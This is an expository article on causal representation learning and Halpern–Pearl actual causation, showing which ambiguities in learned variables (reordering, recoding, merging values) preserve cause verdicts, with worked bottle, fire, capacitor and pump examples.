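# Which ambiguities in a learned representation leave Halpern–Pearl actual-cause verdicts unchanged

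## Actual causes and what a learned representation leaves undetermined

Actual causation, or token causation, is the relation between two particular events when one brought about the other, as in "The faulty brakes caused the accident." Type causation concerns what tends to follow from what, as in "Smoking causes lung cancer," which would stay true even if a particular smoker's tumour had another origin. Courts need actual causes to decide who pays for a burnt house, and engineers need them to work out why a machine failed.

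Under the law's but-for test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test runs into trouble when a backup cause would have produced B anyway. Suppose two fires are closing in on a house and fire A gets there first. The house would have burned down without fire A, yet many juries would still blame fire A. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that handles such cases and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), which reviews several rival proposals, describes the Halpern–Pearl (HP) definitions as the most influential account, but adds that no universal mathematical definition of actual causality has emerged.

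An HP verdict is relative to a causal model, and somebody has to choose that model's variables. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl accept that an event can be a cause in one model and not in a closely related one. They see this as an advantage, because it turns disagreements about causes into disagreements about which model describes the world better. This answer works well when people chose the variables and can defend them, but less well when a machine-learning system extracted the variables from images or sensor readings, because the data usually fit many sets of variables equally well. If two of those sets gave different causes for the same accident, more data of the same sort would not settle which was right.

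### Causal models, contexts and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and equations. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, splits the variables into exogenous ones, which stand for background factors, and endogenous ones. Each endogenous variable has exactly one equation, which determines its value from the values of the other variables. The equals sign works like assignment in a computer program. The equation X = Y + U sets X once Y and U have values, but it does not imply that changing X would change Y. The equations contain no loops, so no variable influences itself.

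A context is one setting of all the exogenous variables. It determines what actually happened, because solving the equations in order, starting with the variables that depend only on exogenous ones, gives each endogenous variable exactly one value. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Halpern writes [Y ← y]φ for the claim that φ would hold after an intervention that sets Y to y, and (M, u) ⊨ [Y ← y]φ when that claim is true in model M and context u. A primitive event is a statement of the form X = x, where X is an endogenous variable and x is one of its values.

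The standard example is a story about a bottle. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at it. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, and his rock would have done the job a moment later. The model has five endogenous variables, each with value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- ST (Suzy throws) and BT (Billy throws), which the context sets directly
- SH (Suzy's rock hits), with the equation SH = ST
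- BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle), with the equation BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS (the bottle shatters), with the equation BS = SH ∨ BH

When Suzy and Billy both throw, ST = 1 and BT = 1, so SH = 1. This makes BH = 0, and the bottle shatters (BS = 1). If ST were set to 0, SH would become 0 and BH would become 1, so Billy's rock would shatter the bottle anyway. Suzy's throw is therefore not a cause of the shattering under the but-for test. Billy's throw also fails the test, so the shattering has no cause under this test.

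### The modified definition, clause by clause

Halpern's 2015 "modified" definition has three conditions. Let X = x be the candidate cause, where X is one or more variables, and let φ be the outcome.

AC1 requires that X = x and φ both hold in the actual context, so an event that did not happen can be neither a cause nor an effect.

AC2 is the but-for test with one extra freedom. There must be a set W of other endogenous variables, possibly empty, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that φ fails when one changes X to x′ and holds W at the values w that it actually had:

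(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

The set W, its values w and the alternative x′ together form a witness to the causal claim. The variables in W may be held fixed only at their actual values. People argue about the bottle in the same way. When someone objects that Billy would have broken it anyway, the natural reply is that Billy's rock never hit it.

AC3 requires X to be minimal, meaning that no strict subset of X satisfies AC2. Without AC3, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire. When a cause needs several conjuncts, each conjunct is part of a cause. The verdict on an event is therefore that it is a cause, part of a cause, or neither.

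For Suzy, AC1 holds because she threw and the bottle shattered. For AC2, let W = {BH}. If we hold BH at its actual value, 0, and set ST to 0, then SH = 0 by its equation. BH stays at 0 because the intervention overrides its equation, so BS = 0 ∨ 0 = 0 and the bottle does not shatter. AC3 holds for any single variable because the only smaller set is the empty set, and holding variables at their actual values changes nothing. So ST = 1 is a cause of BS = 1.

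Billy's throw is neither a cause of the bottle shattering nor part of one. If BT is set to 0, there are sixteen possible choices of W from the other four variables, but under all of them ST and SH stay at 1 and the bottle still shatters. Freezing SH at 0 would prevent this, but AC2 only allows variables to be frozen at their actual values, and SH was 1. BT = 1 can't be part of a larger cause either. Changing a set of variables that includes BT can prevent the shattering only if the set also includes ST, SH or BS, since otherwise SH remains 1. But ST = 1, SH = 1 and, trivially, BS = 1 each satisfy AC2 alone, so every such larger set fails AC3.

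The original (2001) and updated (2005) versions share AC1 and AC3 with the modified version but have a looser AC2. They let one set W to values it did not actually have, for instance by supposing that Billy never threw, and add a sufficiency condition to rule out false causes that this freedom would allow. In the original version, φ must still hold when X keeps its actual value, W takes the supposed values, and any subset of the remaining variables is reset to its actual values. Mark Hopkins and Pearl showed by example that this condition was too weak. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. If we suppose that B had shot and C had not, the death depends on A's loading, so the original definition counts A's loading as a cause even though B never fired. The updated version rules this out by requiring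 φ to hold when any subset of the supposed values is imposed. If we suppose only that C had not shot, B still does not shoot and the prisoner lives, so A's loading is not a cause. The modified version needs no sufficiency condition because it holds W at its actual values, which satisfy the condition automatically.

Under all three versions, every but-for cause is a cause, and Suzy's throw is a cause but Billy's is not. Halpern also proved that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a full cause under the other two, so the modified definition is the strictest. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) restates this implication and applies the three versions to fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how component failures combine. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) build on the modified version, partly because it is the simplest to state.

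### How much hangs on the variables

Removing SH and BH from the bottle model leaves BS = ST ∨ BT, in which Suzy's and Billy's throws play identical roles. Neither throw is a cause by itself, but the conjunction ST = 1 ∧ BT = 1 is a cause, and each throw is part of it. In the original model, Suzy's throw was a cause and Billy's was neither a cause nor part of one. The verdicts differ even though the same combinations of throws break the bottle in both models.

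Halpern extends the point with a forest-fire example. Lightning strikes (L = 1) and an arsonist drops a match (MD = 1), and either alone would have started the fire. One can add variables for the mechanism, with A for "lightning only", B for "match only" and C for "both". In every row of the table below, the fire (FF) depends on L and MD in the same way, and only the intermediate variables differ.

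| Equation for the fire | Lightning | Match |
|---|---|---|
| FF = L ∨ MD | part of a cause | part of a cause |
| FF = A ∨ B ∨ C | cause | cause |
| FF = L ∨ B | cause | neither |

In the second row, freezing A and B at 0 and removing the lightning sets C to 0 as well, so there is no fire. The same method works for the match. In the third row, freezing B at 0 shows that the fire needed the lightning, but no choice of frozen variables shows that it needed the match. Every possible verdict on the arsonist can therefore be reached, depending on how the modeller represents the steps leading to the fire. Halpern defends this, arguing that including the mechanism variables in the model suggests the modeller cares how the fire came about.

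The three models in the fire example have different numbers of variables, and a modeller chose each one deliberately, so the example does not yet show that ambiguity in a learned representation can change a verdict. Identifiability theorems usually describe more limited ambiguities, in which the number of variables stays the same and every state of one representation can be translated into a state of the other and back without loss. Whether such translations can also change a verdict has to be worked out separately, and the answer depends on the kind of translation.

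### Why data leave the variables open

Causal representation learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to recover causal variables, and the graph connecting them, from low-level observations such as pixels. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual setup. Unobserved, or latent, variables Z = (Z₁, …, Zₙ) follow a causal model, and an unknown function g, the generator, maps them to observations such as pixel values P = g(Z). The system must recover Z from many observed values of P.

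It cannot get all the way back, and the reason takes one line of algebra. Let h be any invertible transformation of the latent variables. Define new variables Ẑ = h(Z) and a new generator ĝ that first undoes h and then applies g. Then

ĝ(Ẑ) = g(h⁻¹(h(Z))) = g(Z) = P

Z and g produce the same images as Ẑ and ĝ, pixel for pixel, so collecting more images cannot distinguish the two pairs.

An alternative can be excluded only by assumptions that it violates. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, work out exactly which transformations remain possible. A transformation remains possible if it turns one permitted generator into another and also turns one permitted distribution of the latent variables into another. Their simplest example is classical factor analysis, in which the latent variables are independent standard Gaussians and the generator is linear. Rotating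 two such variables by any angle gives two independent standard Gaussians again, so every rotation remains possible. Assuming instead that the variables are independent and non-Gaussian, without fixing their distributions in advance, excludes the rotations and leaves only reordering and rescaling. Data from several environments can also help exclude transformations, since a transformation must then meet the condition on distributions in every environment.

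The remaining transformations form the ambiguity class. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) says that a learned encoder f, which maps observations to estimated variables, identifies the latent variables "up to G" if applying g and then f is equivalent to some transformation h in the class G. A theorem of this kind guarantees that h belongs to G but does not specify which member of G it is.

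### Five ambiguity classes

The mildest ambiguity is permutation. The system finds the right variables and lists them in an order of its own:

Ẑⱼ = Z_π(j), where π reorders the indices 1 to n.

In an elementwise recoding the system finds each variable separately but on an unknown scale:

Ẑⱼ = hⱼ(Zⱼ), where each hⱼ is an invertible function of a single variable.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with an electrical circuit whose factors are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. A system that returned tanh T, R³, the cube root of I and sinh V would recover all four up to elementwise recoding. In practice, permutation and recoding usually occur together, and the survey *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) equates the goal of "disentangling" latent factors with recovering them up to these two ambiguities and no others.

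Sometimes a system can separate groups of variables from each other but not the variables within a group. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, call this block-level identifiability and consider it weaker but often more realistic. Divide the variables into blocks B₁, …, B_K. Then, apart from a possible reordering of the blocks,

Ẑ[Bₖ] = Ψₖ(Z[Bₖ]), where each Ψₖ is an invertible function of the whole block.

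For example, a robot's two position coordinates might form a block. The learned representation would keep all the information about the robot's position, but the two learned coordinates could be those of any warped grid laid over the floor.

Mixing with causes is more peculiar. Ng and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how the mechanisms vary between environments, that a system can recover the whole causal graph while some of its variables remain contaminated by their own causes:

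Ẑᵢ = hᵢ(Zᵢ, sur(Zᵢ)), up to reordering.

The set sur(Zᵢ) contains the "surrounding parents" of Zᵢ, which are the direct causes of Zᵢ that also directly cause everything Zᵢ directly affects. In the paper's example, Z₁ and Z₃ both affect Z₂. Z₂ affects nothing, so the extra condition rules out neither cause, and both are surrounding parents. The learned version of Z₂ may therefore depend on all three variables. Z₁ and Z₃ have no causes in the model, so each is recovered up to a recoding.

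Affine ambiguity, finally, lets every learned variable be a weighted sum of all the true ones. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025) derives it for generators that are polynomials of a suitable kind:

Ẑ = ΛZ + b, where Λ is an invertible matrix and b a fixed vector.

In the circuit, each learned number would then combine temperature, resistance, current and voltage. This kind of ambiguity includes rotations, shifts and changes of unit.

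The classes overlap. Reordering is an affine map in which Λ only shuffles coordinates, and a block that holds one variable leaves only an elementwise recoding. Most of the formulas come from theorems about continuous variables, whereas HP models usually have variables with finitely many values. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) represents an ambiguity among K binary latent variables as a permutation of their 2ᴷ joint states. Two binary variables have four joint states and therefore 24 permutations. Only eight of these amount to swapping the variables, exchanging the labels 0 and 1 of one or both, or a combination of the two, while the other sixteen mix the variables.

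### One event in two representations

*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) sensibly requires a claim of identifiability to specify a component and a downstream use. Here the use is a verdict about actual causes. Xi and Bloem-Reddy give a suitable general definition. A task is anything computed from a fitted model and its latent variables, and it is identifiable if every equivalent fit gives the same output. If a verdict is identifiable in this sense, two research groups can fit different but equivalent models to the same data and still reach the same verdict.

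They also warn that if both groups set their latent variables to the same list of numbers c and generate an image, the images will generally differ, because c has no shared meaning across the two models. The question "was Ẑ₂ = 1 a cause?" has the same problem, since Ẑ₂ may encode Suzy's throw in one model and the colour of the bottle in another. One has to start from an event in the world, such as Billy's throw, and find out how each representation encodes it.

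So let E be the set of latent states in which the event happens and O the set in which the outcome happens. Take a causal model M over the variables Z, with the context u that describes the actual case, and a second admissible model M̂ over Ẑ = h(Z), with its own context û for the same case. In the second model the event is h(E) and the outcome h(O). The verdict is determinate under an ambiguity class G if

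verdict(M, u; E, O) = verdict(M̂, û; h(E), h(O)) for every h in G.

M̂ must also have its own equations, which h does not always determine. The comparison is between two admissible models, neither of which is assumed to be the true one, because it is disputable whether any model in the class is. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that choosing one as the ground truth is arbitrary, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats "ground-truth" variables only as reference points for stating what one can recover.

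There is a catch in the formula, which is that the right-hand side may not exist. In the HP definitions an outcome can be any Boolean combination of primitive events, so with finitely many states it survives translation: whatever set of states h(O) is, some combination of "and", "or" and "not" describes it. A cause has to be a conjunction of primitive events. Suppose a system replaces the pair (ST, BT) by (ST, D), where D = 1 if exactly one of the two children throws. Nothing is lost, since one can compute BT from ST and D. But "Billy throws" has become

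(ST = 1 ∧ D = 0) ∨ (ST = 0 ∧ D = 1)

which is a disjunction, and the HP definitions give no verdict on disjunctions. One could pick out the half that is true in the actual case, ST = 1 ∧ D = 0, but that is the event of both children throwing, and nobody asked about that.

Excluding disjunctive causes is a problem here, because the disjunction is an ordinary throw that a change of variables has spread over two coordinates. Halpern and Pearl did not think the exclusion lost much, because once all the facts are known, "A or B caused it" can only mean that A did or that B did. That reasoning is fair for a modeller who picked sensible variables to begin with.

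Allowing disjunctions everywhere does not work either. Halpern and Pass generalise the definition so that causes can be arbitrary formulas, and they leave the choice of permitted witnesses adjustable. They show that if a witness may be a disjunction, Billy's throw becomes a cause of the bottle shattering. The witness is the true statement "SH = 0 or BH = 0", which is held fixed. On their reading of such conditionals in causal models, it is enough that some way of making this statement true without Billy's throw leaves the bottle whole, and setting BT, SH and BH all to 0 does so.

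The restriction to single values therefore limits both which events can be causes and which facts one may freeze. Suzy's throw counted as a cause only because the model had a variable, BH, whose value recorded that Billy's rock did not hit. If no single variable in a representation records that fact, "Suzy throws" might still be a primitive event, but there might be no equivalent of the freeze that made it a cause.

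## Permutations and recodings of single variables

Reordering the variables and recoding each of them separately leaves HP verdicts unchanged, as long as the equations change along with the values. Each variable in one representation corresponds to exactly one variable in the other, so the fact that BH was 0 is still a fact about one variable, and one can still freeze that variable.

### Results that leave only this ambiguity

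Fan, Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *TRACE*, reach this ambiguity class using data collected over time. They study systems in which the latent variables at each moment depend on those a moment earlier, plus noise. One example is a car entering a bend, where the relations between steering, speed and sideways acceleration shift gradually. They prove that the learned variables match the true ones up to reordering and elementwise recoding, and that each recoding is strictly monotonic, meaning that it always rises or always falls. The proof assumes an invertible generator and training data labelled with several regimes, such as straight driving and steady cornering. The latent variables must also depend on the past in sufficiently different ways across regimes. In the paper's model, a weight matrix describes each regime, and it is roughly enough for the matrices' differences from the first regime's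 matrix to be linearly independent. This condition limits a system with d latent variables to d + 1 regimes.

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* reaches the same result for binary latent variables without time series, interventions or several environments. It mainly assumes sparsity, meaning that each measurement depends on only some of the latent variables, and no latent variable affects every measurement that another one affects. The proof first narrows the alternatives to permutations of the joint states, and the sparse structure then leaves only reorderings of the variables combined with swaps of 0 and 1. A monotonicity assumption removes the swaps. On a school test, for example, it would mean that pupils with every skill a question needs do better on it than pupils who lack one, which determines which value represents having the skill. For latent variables with more than two values,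 a corollary leaves only reorderings of the variables and relabellings of each variable's values. The corollary does not assume monotonicity, but it requires each measurement's noise-free value to differ for every combination of the latent values it depends on.

Pairs of observations from before and after an intervention are also enough to identify the latent variables, as *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) proves for smooth, invertible generators. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes the remaining ambiguity as relabelling and elementwise reparameterisation. For linear generators, the only recodings left are changes of scale. According to the review of earlier work in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026), the latent variables cannot be recovered more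 precisely than up to order and scale without further assumptions about them. If the latent equations are also linear, the graph and the variables can be recovered up to scale from one hard intervention on each variable, which cuts that variable off from its causes.

Some results narrow the ambiguity to this class for only part of the system. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) models how cells change after a perturbation. It recovers the perturbation-responsive states up to reordering and rescaling, but the other states only as a block, up to an invertible linear map. The argument below does not cover verdicts that depend on freezing a single coordinate of that block.

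A more important difference between these results is whether they cover the equations. The 2022 paper on paired data counts two models as equivalent only if their equations match after translation. Fan and colleagues' theorem concerns the values of the latent variables. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* recovers the latent graph only up to Markov equivalence, so it cannot distinguish graphs that imply the same conditional independences. If there are only two latent variables, A and B, and one affects the other, the graphs A → B and B → A are Markov equivalent, but they can give opposite verdicts because changing an effect in a causal model does not change its causes. Matching equations must therefore be assumed separately.

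### Why verdicts carry over

Let M have the endogenous variables Z₁, …, Zₙ, and let M̂ have Ẑ₁, …, Ẑₙ. Renumber the variables of M̂ so that Ẑᵢ is the partner of Zᵢ. The HP definitions never use the numbering, so this deals with permutations. For each i, let hᵢ be a bijection from the values of Zᵢ to the values of Ẑᵢ, that is, a one-to-one pairing that leaves no value out on either side. Let k be a bijection from the contexts of M to those of M̂, and write h(z) for the result of recoding every entry of a setting z. If Fᵢ is the equation for Zᵢ and F̂ᵢ the equation for Ẑᵢ, the matching condition is

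F̂ᵢ(k(u), h(z)) = hᵢ(Fᵢ(u, z)) for every context u and setting z.

Recoding the inputs and then applying the new equation gives the same result as applying the old equation and then recoding its output.

The main step is to show that interventions commute with the translation. That is, if the intervention Y ← y in context u gives the variables of M the values z, then the translated intervention Ŷ ← h(y) in context k(u) gives the variables of M̂ the values h(z).

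The proof goes through the variables in causal order, each one after the variables its equation depends on. The same order works for both models, because by the matching condition F̂ᵢ responds to Ẑⱼ only if Fᵢ responds to Zⱼ. Take any variable Zᵢ and suppose the claim holds for all earlier ones. There are two cases:

- The intervention sets Zᵢ to yᵢ. Then the translated intervention sets Ẑᵢ to hᵢ(yᵢ), as required.
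- The intervention leaves Zᵢ alone, so the equations determine both values. The inputs that matter to F̂ᵢ are the context and the earlier variables, which already have the values hⱼ(zⱼ). By the matching condition, Ẑᵢ = hᵢ(Fᵢ(u, z)) = hᵢ(zᵢ).

The first variable in the order has no earlier ones, so the same two cases start the induction.

Now translate formulas. Replace each primitive event Zᵢ = a by Ẑᵢ = hᵢ(a), replace each intervention by its translation, and keep "and", "or" and "not" as they are. Since hᵢ never sends two values to one, Ẑᵢ = hᵢ(a) is true in M̂ exactly when Zᵢ = a is true in M. For every causal formula ψ with translation ψ̂, it follows that

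(M, u) ⊨ ψ if and only if (M̂, k(u)) ⊨ ψ̂.

The three HP conditions consist of such formulas. AC1 carries over directly. For AC2 in the modified definition, if M has a witness, its translation is a witness in M̂. The frozen values are still the actual ones because the actual state of M̂ is the translation of the actual state of M. The converse is also needed, since Billy's verdict depends on there being no witness. It holds because every value in M̂ is the translation of some value in M, so every witness in M̂ is the translation of a witness in M.

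Under the original and updated definitions, h translates the non-actual values of W in the same way. Their sufficiency conditions consist of one causal formula for each choice of subsets, and each formula keeps its truth value. AC3 then holds in one model exactly when it holds in the other, because the sets of variables that satisfy AC1 and AC2 correspond, and so do their subsets. So the verdict is the same in both models under all three definitions.

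A verdict concerns only one context, so it does not require the full bijection k. It is enough that M̂ has a context û that matches the actual context u in the equation above for every setting z. Whether the data determine û depends on the noise terms.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, use a more general form of the commuting step. For any invertible change of representation T, they define a translated model with the equations T ∘ F ∘ T⁻¹ and translate each intervention I into T ∘ I ∘ T⁻¹. The solutions of the two models then correspond for any such T. However, an HP witness needs interventions that set variables to constants, and a translated intervention may no longer do so. Recodings of single variables avoid this problem because setting Zᵢ to y becomes setting Ẑᵢ to hᵢ(y). Their theorem is about causal abstraction, the relation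 between a detailed model and a coarser one, and does not cover actual causes.

*Equivalent Causal Models* (2020) suggests using this sort of stability to judge definitions of actual causation. Equivalent models should give the same verdict on whether one event caused another in a given context. The HP definitions pass this test for recodings. The paper uses a wider notion of equivalence, which compares models that share only some of their variables.

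### The bottle with a swapped variable

Suppose a system learns the five variables of the bottle story but lists BH first and swaps its values, so that Ẑ₁ = 1 means that Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle. The equations have to change to match:

| Original variable | Learned variable | Equation in the learned model | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH | Ẑ₁ = 1 − BH | Ẑ₁ = ¬Ẑ₃ ∨ Ẑ₄ | 1 |
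| ST | Ẑ₂ = ST | set by the context | 1 |
| BT | Ẑ₃ = BT | set by the context | 1 |
| SH | Ẑ₄ = SH | Ẑ₄ = Ẑ₂ | 1 |
| BS | Ẑ₅ = BS | Ẑ₅ = Ẑ₄ ∨ ¬Ẑ₁ | 1 |

If Suzy does not throw (Ẑ₂ = 0), then Ẑ₄ = 0 and Ẑ₁ = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, so Ẑ₅ = 0 ∨ 1 = 1 and the bottle still shatters. Her throw fails the but-for test, as before. If we also freeze Ẑ₁ at its actual value, which is 1 in this model, then Ẑ₅ = 0 ∨ 0 = 0 and the bottle does not shatter, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If Billy does not throw (Ẑ₃ = 0), Ẑ₄ stays at 1 under every permitted freeze that leaves Suzy's variables alone or holds them at 1, and the bottle shatters every time.

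Under the looser definitions, Halpern uses the sufficiency condition to rule out Billy's throw as a cause. If Suzy does not throw, the shattering depends on Billy's throw, but the condition fails because resetting BH to its actual value of 0 leaves the bottle whole even though Billy throws. In the learned model, one resets Ẑ₁ to 1 instead, which gives Ẑ₅ = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, so the condition rules out Billy's throw for the same reason.

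### Different stories with the same structure

The swap changed the value for "Billy's rock does not hit" from 0 to 1 but did not change the verdicts. The HP definitions do not reserve 0 for things that did not happen. This is convenient for learned representations, but it also means the definitions cannot distinguish two events that play the same role in the equations, even if people judge them differently.

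An example from Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, shows how far this goes. A homeowner is away, the weather is hot and dry (H = 1), the neighbour does not water the flowers (N = 0), and the flowers die. The natural equation for their death is D = H ∧ ¬N. Now pair each of the two causes with the other and swap the values:

Ĥ = 1 − N and N̂ = 1 − H.

The equation becomes D = Ĥ ∧ ¬N̂, and the actual values are Ĥ = 1 and N̂ = 0. This is the original model with the weather and the neighbour swapped, so by the invariance argument the two must have the same verdict, and both are but-for causes.

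Some writers whom Halpern and Hitchcock cite disagree, holding that the weather, not the neighbour's negligence, killed the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism and think it affects any definition that relies on counterfactuals. To address it, they add a ranking of situations by how normal they are, which a change of representation would also have to carry over.

### Continuous variables and thresholds

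Halpern's 2015 definition assumes finitely many variables with finitely many values each. The induction runs over the variables, so it still works when a variable has infinitely many values. But finite combinations of statements of the form Q = q can then no longer describe every outcome. For example, none is equivalent to "the charge is above 6", which covers infinitely many values.

Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, extend the modified definition to such cases and keep AC1 to AC3 almost intact. The intervention in AC2 must be one the model allows. Since an intervention may now have several possible results, AC2 requires only that φ fail in at least one of them. They also let φ come from a richer language, with phrases such as "at all times after 4". An outcome can then be any set O of states that the language can describe, and in a recoded model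 it becomes h(O).

In one of Peters and Halpern's examples, a capacitor breaks down if its charge Q exceeds 6. If nobody intervenes, the charge passes 6 just after time 4. Grounding the capacitor at time 4 brings the charge down to 0 but does not prevent the breakdown, because the charge later climbs past 6. Setting the current to zero for that one instant does prevent it, and they conclude that the zero current at time 4 is an actual cause of the capacitor not breaking down.

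Suppose a learned representation stores the charge as Q̂ = h(Q). A continuous invertible function on an interval either always rises or always falls, so there are two cases:

- if h rises, Q > 6 becomes Q̂ > h(6)
- if h falls, Q > 6 becomes Q̂ < h(6)

With Q̂ = Q³, the capacitor's breakdown condition Q > 6 becomes Q̂ > 216. With Q̂ = e^(−Q), it becomes Q̂ < e^(−6), or about 0.0025. The current may also be recoded, so that another number represents zero current. The verdict on the current stays the same in each case, provided one translates the threshold.

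Keeping the cutoff at 6 after recoding Q as Q³ would be a mistake, because Q³ > 6 holds for charges above roughly 1.8, which is a different event and may have different causes. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* raises a related worry about learning a continuous variable first and choosing a cutoff afterwards, because the cutoff's meaning can change with the scale. This is a good reason to define the outcome by something observable, such as the breakdown itself, and then find the matching set of learned values.

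The capacitor model has a separate variable for every instant, and with infinitely many variables the induction can fail. Peters and Halpern give the example X₁ = X₂, X₂ = X₃, and so on. These equations contain no loop, but the induction has no first variable to start from, and there are two solutions, all zeros and all ones. Their generalised models therefore list the possible results of each intervention directly. For these models, the commuting step has to be an assumption. The allowed interventions must correspond, and the possible results of each translated intervention must be exactly the translations of the original results. Under this assumption, AC1 to AC3 carry over as before.

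Recoding also preserves the definition's failures. In another of Peters and Halpern's examples, a heater is off and the temperature drops from 20 degrees to 18 in 20 units of time. Having the heater on during any interval would have left the room warmer than 18. But every interval contains shorter intervals for which this is also true, so none is minimal, and AC3 rejects them all. The heater being off at a single instant can still count as a cause, because if it were switched on at that instant, it might stay on for a while. Peters and Halpern see no reason to expect this solution to work in general, and leave a better definition as an open problem. Converting the temperatures to Fahrenheit leaves all these verdicts unchanged.

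### Recodings that merge values

People and learning systems often merge values, for instance by recording a speed only as "moving" or "stopped". Such a recoding has no inverse, so the proof above does not apply directly, but a modified version works under two conditions.

Let cᵢ send each value of Zᵢ to a coarser value, with every coarse value in use. The first condition is that every equation must still be a function of the recoded values:

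if c(z) = c(z′), then cᵢ(Fᵢ(u, z)) = cᵢ(Fᵢ(u, z′)).

The second condition is that two states with the same recoded values never differ in whether the outcome happens, so the outcome can still be expressed in those values. The first condition guarantees that a coarse model with equations F̂ᵢ exists for the actual context, and the induction then works with c in place of h. Intervening in the detailed model and then recoding the resulting state gives the same state as applying the recoded intervention in the coarse model.

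A witness in the detailed model therefore gives a witness in the coarse one. Conversely, a coarse witness with the alternative x̂′ gives a detailed witness with any value x′ that recodes to x̂′, because every such x′ leads to a state with the same recoded values, and the outcome fails in all of them. The frozen variables keep their actual detailed values. Under the original and updated definitions, W may take other values, and any detailed values that recode to these will work. The same sets of variables satisfy AC2 in both models, so the same sets are minimal.

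Suppose, for example, that the bottle model records whether Suzy throws gently, throws hard or does not throw, and that either kind of throw would break the bottle. If she throws hard, "Suzy throws hard" is a cause of the shattering in this model, and "Suzy throws" is a cause in the model that merges the two kinds of throw. The merged model cannot distinguish a hard throw from a gentle one, but this does not affect the verdict because a gentle throw would also have broken the bottle.

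The two conditions are close to those required in the literature on causal abstraction. In the version in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, the maps on states and on contexts must both be surjective onto the coarse model, and the two models must agree under every permitted intervention. Zaghw and colleagues call the set of detailed values that map to one coarse value a fibre, and values within a fibre are indistinguishable in their coarse model. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) left for later work the question of whether actual causation could apply across models at different levels of detail. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) addresses this question for stochastic systems, and maps causes found in an abstract model back to the detailed one when the abstraction preserves the variables that must stay fixed.

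The first condition fails easily when a recoding puts its threshold in the wrong place. Suppose pumps A and B each deliver 0, 1 or 2 litres into a tank that overflows at 2 litres or more. A learned representation records only whether each pump ran, so 1 litre and 2 litres both become 1. Both pumps ran and the tank overflowed in all three cases below, so the recoded states are identical. The last column gives the verdict on pump B's delivery under the modified definition.

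| Litres from A | Litres from B | Recoded values | Pump B's delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | cause |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | neither |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 1 | part of a cause |

In the first case the tank would not have overflowed without B. In the second, A's 2 litres were enough alone, while without A the single litre from B would have done nothing, so A is the only cause. In the third, each pump delivered enough by itself, and only removing both deliveries prevents the overflow. (The original and updated definitions count B as a cause every time, because they allow one to suppose that A had delivered less.)

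No equation in the recoded values can be right here, because if only A runs, the tank overflows when A delivers 2 litres but not when it delivers 1. A system trained on the recoded data could still fit an equation, perhaps because one of the two amounts was rare, but it would then have to give B the same verdict in all three cases. If the pumps could also deliver 3 litres, however, a representation that recorded 2 and 3 as the same value would preserve every verdict on the overflow, since either amount makes the tank overflow whatever the other pump does.

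## Noise terms: why knowing the variables is not enough

The invariance proof for recoded variables requires that the two models' equations match and that each model has a context for the same actual case. Having the right variables guarantees neither condition. Even a system that recovers every variable exactly and predicts the result of every experiment may not determine whether one event caused another.

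The difficulty comes from the exogenous variables, which in models of noisy systems are mostly noise terms. These are unmeasured influences that vary randomly from case to case, and each equation usually has one. Experiments show how often an outcome occurs across many cases, but an HP verdict concerns a single case, in which the noise terms had particular values that nobody measured.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

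Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate with medical examples:

- Seeing: what does a symptom tell us about a disease? The answer is an ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x).
- Doing: will my headache go away if I take an aspirin? The answer is P(y | do(x)), where do(x) is an intervention that sets X to x.
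- Imagining: was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? The answer compares what happened with what would have happened to the same person without the aspirin.

HP verdicts belong to the third level, because AC2 concerns what would have happened in the actual context after an intervention.

The three levels can give different impressions of the same system. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, a drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms the others. Doctors mostly give it to patients with a symptom that only resistant patients show. The drug looks helpful in the observed data, where 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated patients. If doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, against 40% if they gave it to nobody. Of the untreated patients who died, about 2% would have lived if they had taken the drug. No experiment can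 measure this last quantity directly, because patients who died untreated can't also be observed with treatment.

Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate the 2% because they wrote the equations themselves. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that, for almost all causal models, the answers at one level do not determine those at higher levels.

Even when we know the equations, we may not know the verdict on a particular patient. If an untreated patient died, the lack of treatment was a but-for cause of death if and only if the patient was resistant. Some resistant patients never show the symptom, so we cannot always tell from the records which context was actual. We may therefore be unable to reach a verdict because we do not know the equations, the context, or both.

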